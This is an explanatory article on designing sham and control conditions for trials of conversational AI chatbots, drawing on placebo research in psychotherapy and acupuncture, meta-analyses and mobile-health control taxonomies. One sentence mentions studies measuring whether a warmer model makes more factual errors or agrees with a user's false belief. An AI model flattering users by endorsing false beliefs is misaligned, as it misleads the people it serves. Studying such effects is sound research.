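# Sham and control conditions for experiments on conversational AI

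## Why is there no inert placebo for a conversation?

Researchers use sham and control conditions as comparisons to find out which part of a treatment or experience caused a change. The best-known example is the placebo in medicine, a pill that looks like the drug being tested but lacks its active chemical. Experiments on conversational AI need similar comparisons because many people now turn to chatbots for company, advice and comfort. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* (Druart, Faria et al., 2026) cites a UK study in which 37% of adults had used chatbots for emotional or mental health support.

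Suppose a company gives a warm, sympathetic chatbot to lonely adults, who talk to it every evening for four weeks and feel better at the end. The cause may be the warmth of the replies, the advice in them, the daily routine of talking, the hope that the chatbot would help, or the passage of four weeks, in which some would have recovered anyway. Measuring the same people before and after cannot separate these explanations.

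### Effects as differences

The company would need to know how the same people would have felt after the same four weeks without the warm chatbot. This is called the counterfactual. If Y(1) is a person's loneliness score with the chatbot and Y(0) is their score without it, the effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), but nobody can observe both scores.

Random assignment solves the problem for groups, though not for individuals. Researchers randomly assign people to the chatbot or to the control condition, which is whatever the comparison group receives. The two groups then differ at the outset only by chance, even in things nobody measured. The control group's average therefore estimates the average that the chatbot group would have had under the control condition, with an error that shrinks as the groups grow.

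The measured effect of a chatbot depends on what it is compared with. In a hypothetical experiment, average loneliness falls by 8 points among people who use a warm chatbot, by 7 points among people who use a neutral chatbot that covers the same topics in a flat tone, and by 5 points among people on a waiting list. The warm chatbot's effect is 3 points compared with the waiting list, but 1 point compared with the neutral chatbot. Researchers often express such differences as an effect size, d, the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 10 points, the two effects are d = 0.3 and d = 0.1. Both figures are correct, but the larger one is relevant to whether to offer the chatbot at all, and the smaller one to whether to make it warm.

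The fall of 5 points on the waiting list is plausible. People tend to join a study when they feel unusually bad, and unusually bad scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, a pattern known as regression toward the mean. *The placebo effect revisited* (Kirsch, 2013) illustrates this with hypothetical scores from before and after a treatment that have no relation to each other. The people who started worst still seem to improve most, although nothing has helped them. Improvement correlates with initial severity at 0.71, close to the 1/√2 expected when two independent scores have the same spread.

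### Why removing the ingredient fails for talk

A drug placebo has the same colour, size and taste as the real pill, and patients take it on the same schedule from the same doctor. In a double-blind trial, neither patient nor doctor knows who has which pill, so hope and attention should be equal in both groups. The method works because a manufacturer can remove the active ingredient without changing anything the patient perceives.

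A conversation has no inert placebo because the words that deliver the treatment are also its active ingredient. Removing the sympathy from "That sounds exhausting, no wonder you're worn out" leaves a visibly different sentence. Gaab, Locher and Blease (2018), in *Placebo and Psychotherapy*, hold that neither single nor double blinding is possible in psychotherapy because the treatment relies entirely on what therapist and patient say to each other. Chatbots partly reduce this difficulty, since the software has no stake in which group does better and a user who has seen only the neutral version has nothing to compare it with. But that user still judges from the replies whether they are likely to help.

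A substitute conversation also affects the person who receives it. Gaab and colleagues describe a trial of cognitive behavioural therapy for depressed older people in which the control group talked with a therapist who avoided emotional subjects. If a patient said that her daughter did not like her and never came to visit, the therapist would ask how many children she had. Patients rated these sessions as acceptable. But people discuss their feelings with friends, clerics and hairdressers, and a listener who avoids them is behaving oddly. A chatbot that replied this way might leave a lonely user feeling snubbed. If users of a warm chatbot then did better, part of the difference could be due to harm done by the control chatbot.

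Blease (2018) reports in *Psychotherapy and Placebos* that Kirsch, Wampold and Kelley consider the search for a placebo misguided. They start from the medical usage, in which a placebo effect is any effect that does not come from a treatment's physical properties. Psychotherapy by definition works through something other than physical properties, so all its effects would be placebo effects, and a trial that controlled for them would have nothing left to measure. The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot.

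Blease argues that a psychological effect need not be a placebo effect. Someone who learns to notice a distorted thought, for example, has gained more than the expectation of getting better. On this view, controlled trials of talk are possible in principle but very hard in practice, which seems the sounder conclusion. Blease also suggests that avatars might one day let researchers control the features that all therapies share, such as empathy. Language models now offer something close to that, since a researcher can vary how sympathetically the same system answers thousands of people.

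### Placebos relative to a theory

If no conversation is inert, a placebo for conversation needs a definition that does not depend on inertness. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum gave one in *The placebo concept in medicine and psychiatry* (1986). He describes every treatment as a set of factors, which a theory of how the treatment works divides into two groups. Characteristic factors are the ones that heal, according to the theory. Incidental factors are everything else that comes with the treatment, such as time, attention, novelty and hope. A treatment is a placebo for a disorder if none of its characteristic factors helps with that disorder.

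Under Grünbaum's definition, whether a treatment is a placebo depends on the disorder as well as the theory. His example is a sugar pill, which is not a placebo for a diabetic in insulin shock. The ideal placebo control in a trial therefore contains all the incidental factors of the treatment and none of its characteristic ones. Research on chatbots usually calls the characteristic factors the "active ingredient".

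Gaab and colleagues point to a trial in which two treatments served as placebos for each other. Kim, Wollburg and Roth (2012) taught some patients with panic disorder to breathe in a way that raised the carbon dioxide in their breath, and others to breathe in a way that lowered it. The theories behind the two techniques contradict each other, so at least one group was learning a technique with the wrong active ingredient. Both groups improved equally and kept their gains, while patients on a waiting list showed no significant change.

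The neutral chatbot from the invented example can likewise be a placebo or an active treatment, depending on the theory. Suppose it invites users to describe their worries each evening and answers politely but without sympathy. It is a placebo if warmth is what helps, because it keeps the routine, the attention and the topics but lacks the warmth. But if people benefit from putting their feelings into words, it is an active treatment at full dose. If users of the warm and neutral chatbots improved equally, the result would count against the warmth theory but not against the self-disclosure theory, under which both groups should improve.

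A test of self-disclosure needs a different control, such as the one Ho and colleagues used. Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health* reports that they randomly assigned people to talk about either their feelings on some concern or their schedule for the day. According to *Replika in the Metaverse*, disclosing feelings rather than facts was the key to the psychological benefit among the 98 participants. The placebo was a conversation on a dull subject, because the experiment was not testing the partner's warmth.

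Under another theory, the neutral chatbot falls somewhere in between. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (2025) draws on a model of intimacy in which closeness arises when a reply makes the speaker feel understood, validated and cared for. A flat reply that accurately restates the user's problem might make the user feel understood but not cared for.

Critics have pointed out that Grünbaum's scheme doesn't limit which theory may be used to sort a treatment's ingredients. Trials of cholesterol-lowering drugs once used placebo capsules filled with olive oil, before there was evidence that olive oil itself lowers cholesterol. Researchers had wrongly classed the oil as incidental, based on the theory of the day. Blease adds that therapists of most schools regard empathy and a good working relationship as necessary parts of treatment, so it is doubtful that these should count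 as incidental. Researchers can still use the scheme to design experiments, but given these objections, they have to name the supposed active ingredients before the trial and be ready to revise the list afterwards.

In a chatbot trial, a control that barely engages people will inflate the apparent benefit, as Druart and colleagues note, and one that contains an active element will hide a real benefit. They hypothesize that many trials of chatbots based on language models have poorly matched controls, but they had not begun screening studies for their review when they published its plan in March 2026.

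### Placebo responses and placebo effects

*Implications of placebo and nocebo effects for clinical practice* (Evers, Colloca and colleagues, 2018) reports a consensus among 29 placebo researchers on the difference between the placebo response and the placebo effect, which are often confused in this literature. The placebo response is the whole change that follows an inactive treatment, including natural recovery and regression toward the mean. The placebo effect is the part of that change due to specific mechanisms, chiefly expectancy, which is what participants believe the treatment will do for them. Conditioning, a response learned from earlier treatments, is another mechanism. In Kirsch's example, nearly everyone with a common cold has recovered one month after taking a placebo, so the placebo response is close to 100% but the placebo effect is nil.

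Kirsch calculates the placebo effect by subtracting the change without a placebo from the change after one. In the invented trial, that gives 7 − 5 = 2 points. With a sugar pill, expectancy is a fair explanation of that difference. With a neutral chatbot, the 2 points may also include relief from talking about one's worries or the benefit of a useful suggestion, neither of which is a placebo effect as Evers and colleagues define the term. Subtraction still measures what the neutral chatbot adds over waiting, but not how much of that comes from expectancy.

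A trial in patients with irritable bowel syndrome shows how much a clinician's manner can matter when the treatment is fake. Kaptchuk and colleagues (2008) put some of their 262 patients on a waiting list and gave the others sham acupuncture, with a device that only seems to pierce the skin. Some of the treated patients saw a neutral clinician who restricted conversation, and others saw one who was warm and confident. Kirsch, a member of the research group, reports that patients treated by the neutral clinician did better than those on the waiting list, and that patients treated by the warm clinician did significantly better still.

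Whether the clinician's warmth is incidental or the active ingredient depends on whether the theory is about acupuncture or warmth. In a theory of warmth, the fake needle is part of the background. The trial does not isolate warmth, however. *When Your Doctor “Gets It” and “Gets You”* (2019) describes the warm visits as also including additional conversation and statements about the clinician's experience with the treatment. Attention and expectancy therefore rose together with warmth.

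*The placebo is powerful* (2005), a review of trials, concludes that properly designed psychological placebos work as well as accepted psychotherapies. This could mean that the therapies owe their success to incidental factors, or that the placebos were good enough conversations to count as therapy. Researchers have been looking for a comparison that could settle such questions since Rosenthal and Frank proposed a placebo for psychotherapy in 1956.

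### What a study varies and where it measures

Experiments on chatbots vary three things that are easily confused. Persona is the character a model presents, including its name, role, history and way of speaking. Warmth is the care, sympathy and validation in its replies. Either can occur without the other; a brusque drill instructor, for example, is a persona without warmth. Framing is what participants are told about the system, as opposed to how it behaves.

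Careful designs separate these elements. Ho and colleagues varied framing alongside the subject of the conversation. Every participant talked to a human, but the researchers told some of them that the partner was a chatbot. Those participants benefited as much as the others. *Emotional Support from AI Chatbots* separated two behaviours by having participants discuss a personal source of stress with a partner who offered emotional support, disclosed something in return, did both or did neither.

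Framing and behaviour can also interact. A review, *From robots to chatbots* (2025), describes a study in which people judged a chatbot labelled an expert more harshly when its replies were generic, and judged one without that label more favourably when its replies were personal. An experimenter who changed the label and the replies together could not tell which had produced the result.

Researchers can change a model's behaviour with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. They can also use fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on chosen examples, or activation steering, which adds a chosen direction, at a chosen strength, to the model's internal state while it writes. Whichever method they use, they need a manipulation check, a measurement of whether the conditions differed in the intended feature.

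The comparisons have names too:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Sham chatbot | A chatbot that looks and feels like the one under test but lacks the supposed active ingredient |
| Attention-matched control | An activity that takes the same time and engagement as the tested conversation, without its supposed active ingredient |
| Ablated-persona baseline | The same model with the persona or trait under test removed or neutralised and everything else unchanged |
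| Dismantling design | A comparison of a full treatment with the same treatment minus one component |
| Structural equivalence | A match between conditions in the number, length and format of sessions, in who delivers them and in the topics allowed |

Some studies measure people's mood, attachment, trust or beliefs, while others measure the model's own answers, for instance whether a warmer model makes more factual errors or agrees more often with a user's false belief. The counterfactual is much easier to establish in studies of answers, because a researcher can put the same question to the warm and neutral versions in fresh conversations, and repeat it often enough to average out the randomness in the model's output. There are also no participants whose hopes or natural recovery could distort the result. But an instruction to be warm may have incidental effects, such as making the answers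 longer or vaguer, which could affect their accuracy.

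## What did psychotherapy researchers learn from building placebo treatments?

In 1956, Rosenthal and Frank proposed comparing a therapy with a matched activity that patients had equal faith in but that was inert "from the standpoint of the theory" being tested. Grünbaum's definition, thirty years later, uses the same idea.

Such a placebo is hard to deliver. Therapists know which treatment they are giving, and may give one they do not believe in with less conviction. In *Feasibility of Present-Centered Therapy for Prolonged Grief Disorder* (Vogel, Comtesse and colleagues, 2021), therapists trained in cognitive behavioural therapy tried out a control treatment and found the ban on their usual methods a barrier. Patients can also tell treatments apart, because many know roughly what therapy involves. Someone with panic attacks who is asked about hobbies week after week may conclude that other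 patients are getting the real treatment. That patient then has less hope of improving, and hope was one of the things the placebo had to match.

### Structural equivalence

Even within these limits, some placebos match the therapy much better than others. *Establishing Specificity in Psychotherapy* (Baskin, Tierney, Minami and Wampold, 2003) examined how much a poor match inflates a therapy's apparent benefit. This meta-analysis statistically combined the results of 21 comparisons between a therapy and a placebo treatment, with 913 participants in all, from a search of the years 1994 to 2000.

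Raters judged whether each placebo had the same structure as the therapy, using six criteria:

- the number of sessions
- the length of sessions
- the format, group or individual
- the training of the therapists
- whether therapists adapted the treatment to the individual patient
- whether patients could discuss matters relevant to their problem or had to keep to neutral subjects

The raters saw only the methods sections of the papers, so the results could not sway them.

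Therapies beat structurally unequal placebos by d = 0.465 (8 studies) and structurally equal ones by d = 0.149 (13 studies). If scores follow a bell curve, the average therapy patient did better than about 68% of patients on an unequal placebo, but only about 56% of those on an equal one. Baskin and colleagues concluded that therapies were not demonstrably better than well-designed placebos.

That conclusion goes slightly further than the figures. For the smaller effect, the paper gives the lower limit of the confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the data) as .005 in the text and .055 in a table. The reported variance supports .005. The interval excludes zero with either limit, though only just with .005, and its upper limit is about 0.29. The data therefore favour a small advantage for therapy over no advantage.

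The studies' results also varied more than chance would explain. Q, a statistic that measures how widely results scatter, was 42.81, whereas chance alone would give about 20 at most for a set of this size. The average may therefore not describe any particular therapy, since some therapies could work much better than a well-matched placebo while others work no better. The search for studies also covered only seven years.

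Trials also weren't randomly assigned to have good or bad placebos, so the gap between 0.465 and 0.149 is a correlation across trials. Researchers who carefully match session lengths may be careful in other ways too, or may study disorders that are harder to treat. Still, the gap is in the expected direction. *When a Placebo Is Not a Placebo*, a 2018 review, likewise notes that therapies show smaller advantages over active control conditions than over passive ones such as waiting lists.

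Baskin's result contributed to a larger dispute over whether incidental factors, which psychotherapists usually call common or non-specific factors, produce most of therapy's benefit. DeRubeis, Brotman and Gibbons (2005), in *A Conceptual and Methodological Analysis of the Nonspecifics Argument*, reply to the general argument rather than to Baskin's meta-analysis. They object to averaging across disorders, and compare asking whether one school of therapy is better than another to asking whether insulin is better than an antibiotic without naming the illness.

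DeRubeis and colleagues list four disorders for which a particular therapy has beaten a plausible alternative: obsessive compulsive disorder, panic disorder, social phobia and post-traumatic stress disorder. For panic disorder, cognitive therapy did better in three trials than applied relaxation, a serious treatment designed for such patients. Öst, who invented applied relaxation, ran one of those trials.

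DeRubeis and colleagues admit that patients' hopes or therapists' skill may have differed between the treatments in some of these trials, but they think this is unlikely to explain results that other trials have replicated. Replication makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it is less effective at ruling out a bias that every trial shares. If patients generally find relaxation less convincing than cognitive therapy, each new trial will reproduce that difference in expectancy along with any real effect of the technique.

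Their second argument is that two therapies could work equally well by different routes. Older antidepressants that act mainly on norepinephrine work about as well as newer ones that act on serotonin, yet few people conclude that both work through incidental factors. This is a fair objection to treating every tie between therapies as evidence against active ingredients. A tie is more informative when the theories behind the therapies contradict each other, as in the trial that taught panic patients opposite ways of breathing.

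### A control that became a therapy

One control treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which people continue to suffer psychologically after a traumatic event, became a treatment in its own right. In the standard, trauma-focused therapies, patients confront their memories of the event (exposure) or re-examine their beliefs about it (cognitive restructuring). In the trials that DeRubeis and colleagues cite, exposure worked better than supportive counselling.

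Schnurr and colleagues developed a more demanding comparison, present-centred therapy. According to *A Pilot Study of Mindfulness-Based Exposure Therapy in OEF/OIF Combat Veterans*, they meant it to contain all the elements of effective PTSD treatment that are not specifically trauma-focused. In a group version, veterans met for two hours a week for 16 weeks to discuss current sources of stress and solve problems together, and they did daily homework. They had the support of the group and contact with therapists who knew about PTSD, but no exposure or cognitive restructuring.

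The individual version comes from a manual that Shea and colleagues wrote for a trial with women veterans. A later trial adapted the manual for bereaved people, and this description comes from its protocol, *Treating prolonged grief disorder with prolonged grief-specific cognitive behavioral therapy*. In the first three or four sessions, the therapist establishes a relationship with the patient and explains how symptoms affect daily life. The patient then keeps a structured diary of problems and chooses what to discuss from it. The therapist offers empathy and information, points out recurring themes and encourages the patient to find solutions, but uses no other active techniques. In the last two sessions, they review what the patient has learned.

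Patients did well on this control. *The Evidence for Present‐Centered Therapy as a Treatment for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reviews five trials that compared it with an established treatment, and finds that it worked as well in three of them. Two of the trials also had an untreated group, and patients given present-centred therapy did much better than that group, with effect sizes of 0.74 and above.

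A larger 2019 Cochrane review covered 12 studies with 1,837 participants. It found moderate-quality evidence that present-centred therapy reduced symptoms more than waiting lists or minimal attention, according to the Military Health System's *Present-Centered Therapy for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2026). Eleven of the studies compared present-centred therapy with trauma-focused therapy. They provided low-quality evidence, which did not support the claim that present-centred therapy was no worse at the end of treatment, though any difference may have shrunk later.

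Official bodies now disagree about whether to recommend present-centred therapy for PTSD. According to the Military Health System brief, a 2023 guideline from the US Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense gives it a "Weak For" recommendation. The American Psychological Association finds the evidence insufficient for a recommendation either way, and Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence does not recommend it.

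Some researchers still use present-centred therapy as a placebo. *Efficacy of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety-Related Disorders*, a 2022 meta-analysis, counts it as a psychological placebo. In seven PTSD studies, cognitive behavioural therapy beat psychological placebos by g = 0.14 (g is a version of d corrected for small samples). Results were similar whether the placebo was present-centred therapy or something else. This effect is close to the 0.149 that Baskin and colleagues found for structurally equal placebos, but it comes from PTSD studies alone.

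Present-centred therapy also had a lower dropout rate than trauma-specific treatments, at 22% compared with 36% in three relatively large trials that *Treating PTSD* cites. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but they may no longer be comparable if more people leave one than the other. A chatbot trial could have the same problem if users abandoned a dull control chatbot sooner than the warm one.

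In *Do all psychological treatments really work the same in posttraumatic stress disorder*, Ehlers and colleagues (2010) call the idea of placebo controls in psychological trials problematic. Such controls aim to match elements like a trusting relationship, emotional support, education, hope and homework, all of which may help patients. But Ehlers and colleagues also think researchers can learn from patients who recover in non-directive or present-focused therapy. These patients apparently do not need to confront their memories systematically, and knowing why could improve treatment.

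Like the neutral chatbot in the earlier example, present-centred therapy is a placebo under one theory and may be a treatment under another. If trauma-focused therapy does only slightly better than it in a trial, this means that working on the trauma adds little to the benefit of support, education and problem-solving. Trauma-focused therapy as a whole could still be helping patients substantially.

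### Removing or adding one component

Researchers can remove one part of a therapy instead of inventing a separate placebo. Patricia Resick did this with cognitive processing therapy, a treatment she developed for PTSD. She had thought that patients needed to write a detailed account of the trauma, so she compared the therapy with and without this account. She recalls in *Psychotherapies for PTSD* that the accounts added nothing and delayed improvement until patients had finished them. She has since worked with the shorter version.

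This is a dismantling design. An additive design gives one group an existing treatment and the other the same treatment plus a new component. Researchers call both designs "component studies". Ahn and Wampold (2001), in *Where Oh Where Are the Specific Ingredients*, consider them the closest thing psychotherapy has to a gold standard, because the two groups share all the incidental factors and most of the techniques. They also quote the psychologist Thomas Borkovec, who says that therapists deliver a partial treatment with more confidence than one made up only of incidental factors, so the design eases the problem of unconvinced therapists.

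Their main example is a study of depression by Jacobson and colleagues (1996), which divided cognitive behavioural therapy into three layers. One group received only behavioural activation, which encourages patients to become more active. A second group also learned to deal with the automatic negative thoughts that accompany depressing events. The third received the complete therapy, including work on the deeper beliefs that, according to its theory, cause depression. The groups improved about equally, at the end of treatment and later.

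Ahn and Wampold then pooled 27 comparisons from 20 such studies, published in four journals between 1990 and 1999. The smaller treatments did slightly better on average (d = −0.20), but the confidence interval, −0.54 to 0.15, included zero. They concluded that the supposed active ingredients do not cause the benefits of therapy, and that an occasional positive study must be a fluke.

Bell, Marcus and Goodlad, in *Are the Parts as Good as the Whole* (2013), repeated this analysis with 66 studies and 3,244 participants, and analysed the two designs separately. In dismantling studies, the full treatment had no advantage over the reduced one at the end of treatment (d = 0.01). In additive studies, the extra component had a small benefit for the targeted problem (d = 0.14), which rose to 0.28 at follow-up. The 0.14 benefit lies within Ahn and Wampold's confidence interval, so their results did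 not rule it out. The follow-up figure is less certain, because Flückiger, Del Re and Wampold (2015) reanalysed the data with longitudinal methods and could not reproduce it.

Extra treatment time probably does not explain the benefit, because Bell and colleagues found nearly identical effects at the end of treatment whether or not the added component came with extra sessions. The researchers' views may explain part of the difference between the designs. Researchers rarely add a component they expect to be useless, but they have run many dismantling studies to show that a component is superfluous. Ten of the dismantling studies in the meta-analysis tested eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing, a trauma therapy in which patients move their eyes from side to side, and many of those ten appear to have been designed to debunk the eye movements.

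Most component studies are far too small to detect the effects they look for. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, a trial with two equal groups needs about 16/d² people in each. Therapies beat placebos by about 0.48 on average, and a single component can hardly account for all of that. If it accounts for half, or 0.24, the trial needs about 280 people per group. Bell and colleagues similarly estimated that over 250 are needed, but the studies in their meta-analysis averaged 23 per group. Trials of that size have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is 0.84 or more, and would miss an effect of 0.24 about seven times in eight.

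A null result from one such study is therefore weak evidence that the component does nothing. Pooling the 30 dismantling studies gives stronger evidence, with a confidence interval (−0.11 to 0.12) that makes a sizeable average effect unlikely. But that average covers components as different as eye movements and breathing exercises, so one component could be useful even if most are not.

A true null result would not show that incidental factors produce all the benefit either, because both groups still receive active ingredients. Bell and colleagues compare this with cancer treatment. If chemotherapy plus radiation worked no better than either alone, nobody would conclude that the benefit came from the doctor's attention. They also relay the point that much of the improvement in therapy happens early, so it is credited to whatever comes first, and a component that would have come later looks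 unnecessary.

The effect of one component may also depend on another. Suppose researchers build four chatbots for lonely adults, with or without warmth and with or without practical advice. Loneliness falls by 5 points with neither, 6 with warmth alone, 6 with advice alone and 9 with both. A dismantling study that removed warmth from the full chatbot would estimate its effect at 3 points, while an additive study that added warmth to the bare chatbot would estimate it at 1 point. Both estimates would be correct, because warmth helps more when combined with advice.

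*Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* recommends testing all the combinations for this reason. The main effect of a component is the difference in average outcome between everyone who received it and everyone who did not, averaged over the other components. In the example, the main effect of warmth is 2 points. The design also shows that the two components strengthen each other, which neither simpler study could show. Every participant contributes to the estimate for every component, so estimating the main effects takes no more participants than a single comparison, although detecting an interaction usually takes many more.

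Researchers can try to recover the same information from existing trials with statistical models, but this requires stronger assumptions. *Dismantling Psychological Interventions for Youth with Complex Trauma* uses a component network meta-analysis, which estimates what each ingredient contributes by comparing many differently composed treatments. The model assumes that the contributions add up, so for the four chatbots it would predict a fall of 7 points instead of 9 with both ingredients. It also records each component only as present or absent, which would poorly describe something like warmth that comes in degrees.

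### Adding warmth to a fake treatment

Warmth is present in nearly every therapy, so psychotherapy researchers have mostly studied it by testing whether patients who report a good relationship with their therapist improve more. One meta-analysis that DeRubeis and colleagues discuss found a correlation of 0.22. But some patients may find it easier both to form relationships and to recover, and others may come to like their therapist because they feel better. In one study of cognitive therapy, the quality of the relationship did not predict sudden improvements, but it was higher in the session after one.

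Random assignment avoids this difficulty. In *Components of placebo effect*, Kaptchuk, Kelley and colleagues (2008) treated the practitioner's manner as a component they could add to sham acupuncture. In this trial of 262 patients with irritable bowel syndrome, some saw a neutral clinician (the "limited" group), some saw a warm one (the "augmented" group) and others stayed on a waiting list. Patients in the limited and augmented groups had six sessions over three weeks, each time resting alone in a quiet room for 20 minutes with six to eight sham needles in place.

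Four licensed acupuncturists trained for 20 hours with scripts, a video and role play, then treated both groups. In the limited group, the first conversation took less than five minutes. The practitioner said this was a scientific study and they had instructions not to converse with patients. In the augmented group, the first conversation took 45 minutes. The practitioner asked about symptoms, relationships, lifestyle and what the illness meant to the patient, listened actively, expressed sympathy, and said they had had good experience treating the condition. The researchers filmed every session, and independent raters found that practitioners had kept to the script in 97% of the 102 sessions they checked.

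| Outcome after three weeks | Waiting list | Limited | Augmented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate relief of symptoms | 28% | 44% | 62% |
| Global improvement (1 to 7, where 4 is no change) | 3.8 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Fall in symptom severity (0 to 500) | 30 | 42 | 82 |
| Gain in quality of life (0 to 100) | 3.6 | 4.1 | 9.3 |

The augmented group did significantly better than the limited group on all four measures. For global improvement, the means and standard deviations give an effect size of roughly d = 0.5 for augmented over limited treatment and d = 0.4 for limited treatment over the waiting list. The sham needles alone helped less consistently, since the limited group did not differ significantly from the waiting list on symptom severity or quality of life.

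The researchers told patients only that the trial was a placebo-controlled study of acupuncture, so patients could not guess its purpose by comparing the practitioners' two manners. After three weeks, 76% of the limited group and 84% of the augmented group believed they had received genuine acupuncture, a difference that could easily be chance. Among those who continued for another three weeks, the figure fell to 56% in the limited group but stayed at 84% in the augmented group. The practitioner's warmth and confidence may have kept the treatment credible, so the later effect of the relationship is hard to separate from the effect of expectancy.

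The trial provides good evidence that a practitioner's behavior can change how patients feel, at least on subjective measures. It does not isolate the effect of warmth, since the augmented visits also included about 40 minutes of extra conversation and, as *When Your Doctor “Gets It” and “Gets You”* points out, a display of competence. The limited condition may also have widened the gap by putting patients off, since the practitioner announced that conversation was forbidden. Kaptchuk and colleagues left the relative importance of warmth, empathy, time and positive expectation to future research.

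*Placebos without Deception* (Kaptchuk, Friedlander and colleagues, 2010), a later trial with the same disorder, compared patients who knowingly took a placebo with patients who received no treatment, and matched the two groups' interactions with the staff. A test of warmth must instead vary only the warmth, and keep the treatment, the length of the conversation and the promises constant. Such a test might well find a smaller effect than the 2008 trial did. *Expectancy after the first treatment and response to acupuncture*, a study of treatment for hot flushes, notes that earlier research linked an empathic consultation style to better results from acupuncture, but that more recent research has not replicated the link.

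## What does each kind of control group rule out?

The trials of psychotherapy and acupuncture compared treatments with waiting lists, supportive talk, rival therapies and reduced versions of the same therapy. Trials of health apps use a wider range of comparisons, and researchers often call all of them "the control". *Selecting and describing control conditions in mobile health randomized controlled trials* (Goldberg, Sun and colleagues, 2023) sorts these comparisons into eleven types and grades them in five classes of strength, from V (weakest) to I (strongest).

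### Eleven types of control

Goldberg and colleagues classify controls on five dimensions: whether researchers intend the control to help, how intensive it is, whether its intensity matches the treatment's, whether masking is likely to give both groups the same expectancy, and whether both groups receive it. The table lists the types of control in order of strength, with the main questions that remain if the treatment does better than each one.

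| Control | What the comparison group gets | What remains open | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Nothing during the trial, or a place on a waiting list | Attention, hope, the effect of waiting | V |
| Minimal placebo | A slight activity not meant to help, such as a list-making app | Most of the attention and hope | IV |
| Minimal usual care | Basic care that both groups receive, such as referrals | Attention and hope from the added app | IV |
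| Active placebo | An activity as demanding as the treatment but not meant to help | Any mismatch in use or hope | III |
| Active usual care | A substantial treatment that both groups receive, such as antidepressants | Attention and hope from the added app | III |
| Minimally active app | An app meant to help a little, such as one that teaches about the disorder | Differences in use and hope | III |
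| Other treatment outside an app | Help that is not a frontline treatment, such as a weekend retreat | Differences in format, and which ingredient matters | II |
| Rival app | Another app of similar intensity | Which ingredient matters | I |
| Frontline treatment outside an app | An established treatment, such as online therapy with a clinician's guidance | Differences in format, and which ingredient matters | I |
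| Dismantling design | The treatment without one component | Whether the whole treatment works | I, for the component |
| Additive design | The treatment before a component is added | Whether the whole treatment works | I, for the component |

An untreated group rules out natural recovery and regression toward the mean, which can account for much of the improvement. *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy* cites an analysis of trials with treated, placebo and untreated groups, which attributed 35% of the treatment effect in depression to spontaneous change. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants in Digital-Based Psychological Intervention* cites a meta-analysis by Cuijpers and colleagues, which found that nearly a third of the change in depression was spontaneous and nearly half came from incidental factors. On those estimates, researchers who compared a therapy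 with an untreated group would attribute about two-thirds of the improvement to the therapy, although only about a fifth came from its specific techniques.

Written information gives the comparison group some reason to hope, but it rarely holds people's attention as a chatbot does. In a 2017 trial of Woebot, a chatbot that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy, the comparison group received only information. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* reports that most students in the Woebot group used it nearly every day for two weeks, and that their depression fell significantly. They also generally liked it more than the comparison group liked the information. The therapy's techniques, the daily conversation and the students' enthusiasm could all have contributed to the improvement in depression.

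In trials with usual care, both groups receive the same treatment and one also gets the chatbot. This shows what the chatbot adds in practice, but the extra attention and hope it brings could explain any benefit. An active placebo should rule out those explanations too, but only if people use it as much as the chatbot and expect as much from it. Researchers have to measure both use and expectations.

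Comparing a chatbot with an established treatment is the most demanding test of the chatbot as a whole. But if the chatbot does better, the reason could be its advice, its tone or its availability at any hour. If the two do equally well, the trial alone can't show that either is better than waiting.

Dismantling and additive designs address narrower questions. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes a two-week double-blind trial that gave 81 people a version of Woebot with generative AI and 79 a version that followed fixed rules. Because both were versions of the same product, the comparison could isolate the generative component but could not show whether Woebot as a whole helped anyone.

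The classes describe how demanding a comparison is, not how well it isolates a particular cause. A neutral chatbot is a better control than a human therapist for testing whether warmth helps, even if it belongs to a lower class. The chatbot's class also depends on the theory. It is an active placebo (class III) if warmth is supposed to be the only active ingredient, but a dismantling control (class I for warmth) if warmth is supposed to be one of several.

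### Does waiting make people worse?

Goldberg and colleagues count a waiting list as no treatment, but people who expect treatment later may behave differently from people who expect none. *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies*, a 2024 statement, classifies the two as separate controls and warns that symptoms may persist while patients wait.

In *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (2024), Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues analysed 333 trials with 41,480 participants. Therapy had an advantage of g = 0.95 over waiting lists but 0.63 over usual care. This gap remained after they adjusted for other differences between the trials, such as how researchers recruited patients. People in the therapy groups improved by similar amounts in both kinds of trial, but those on waiting lists improved less than those in usual care (0.37 compared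 with 0.64). Earlier meta-analyses, including one by Furukawa and colleagues, had also found larger effects in trials with waiting lists.

These figures don't show that waiting is harmful, because usual care often includes real treatment. Comparisons with untreated people are more informative. *The Selection of Comparators for Randomized Controlled Trials of Health-Related Behavioral Interventions* (Freedland, King and colleagues, 2019) cites two network meta-analyses, one on depression and one on social anxiety, in which people improved more with no treatment or a placebo than on a waiting list. Network meta-analyses can compare conditions that no single trial tested against each other, but these indirect comparisons are more open to bias because the trials may have recruited different kinds of people.

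Researchers have suggested several reasons why patients on waiting lists can get worse. *The Other Side of the Coin* relates this to the nocebo effect, in which negative expectations make symptoms worse. It also reports the suggestion that patients give up their own ways of coping while they wait for a promising treatment. Mohr, Spring and colleagues (2009), in *The Selection and Design of Control Conditions for Randomized Controlled Trials*, add that asking people on a waiting list not to seek other treatment may suppress a normal route to recovery.

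*Exploratory randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of a waiting list control* (Cunningham, Kypri and McCambridge, 2013) tested the effect of being told to wait. The researchers sent 185 problem drinkers in Toronto the same personalised feedback on their drinking. They told a random half that this was the intervention, and the other half that they were on a waiting list and would receive the intervention in four weeks. Any difference between the groups would therefore come from what people believed about their place in the trial.

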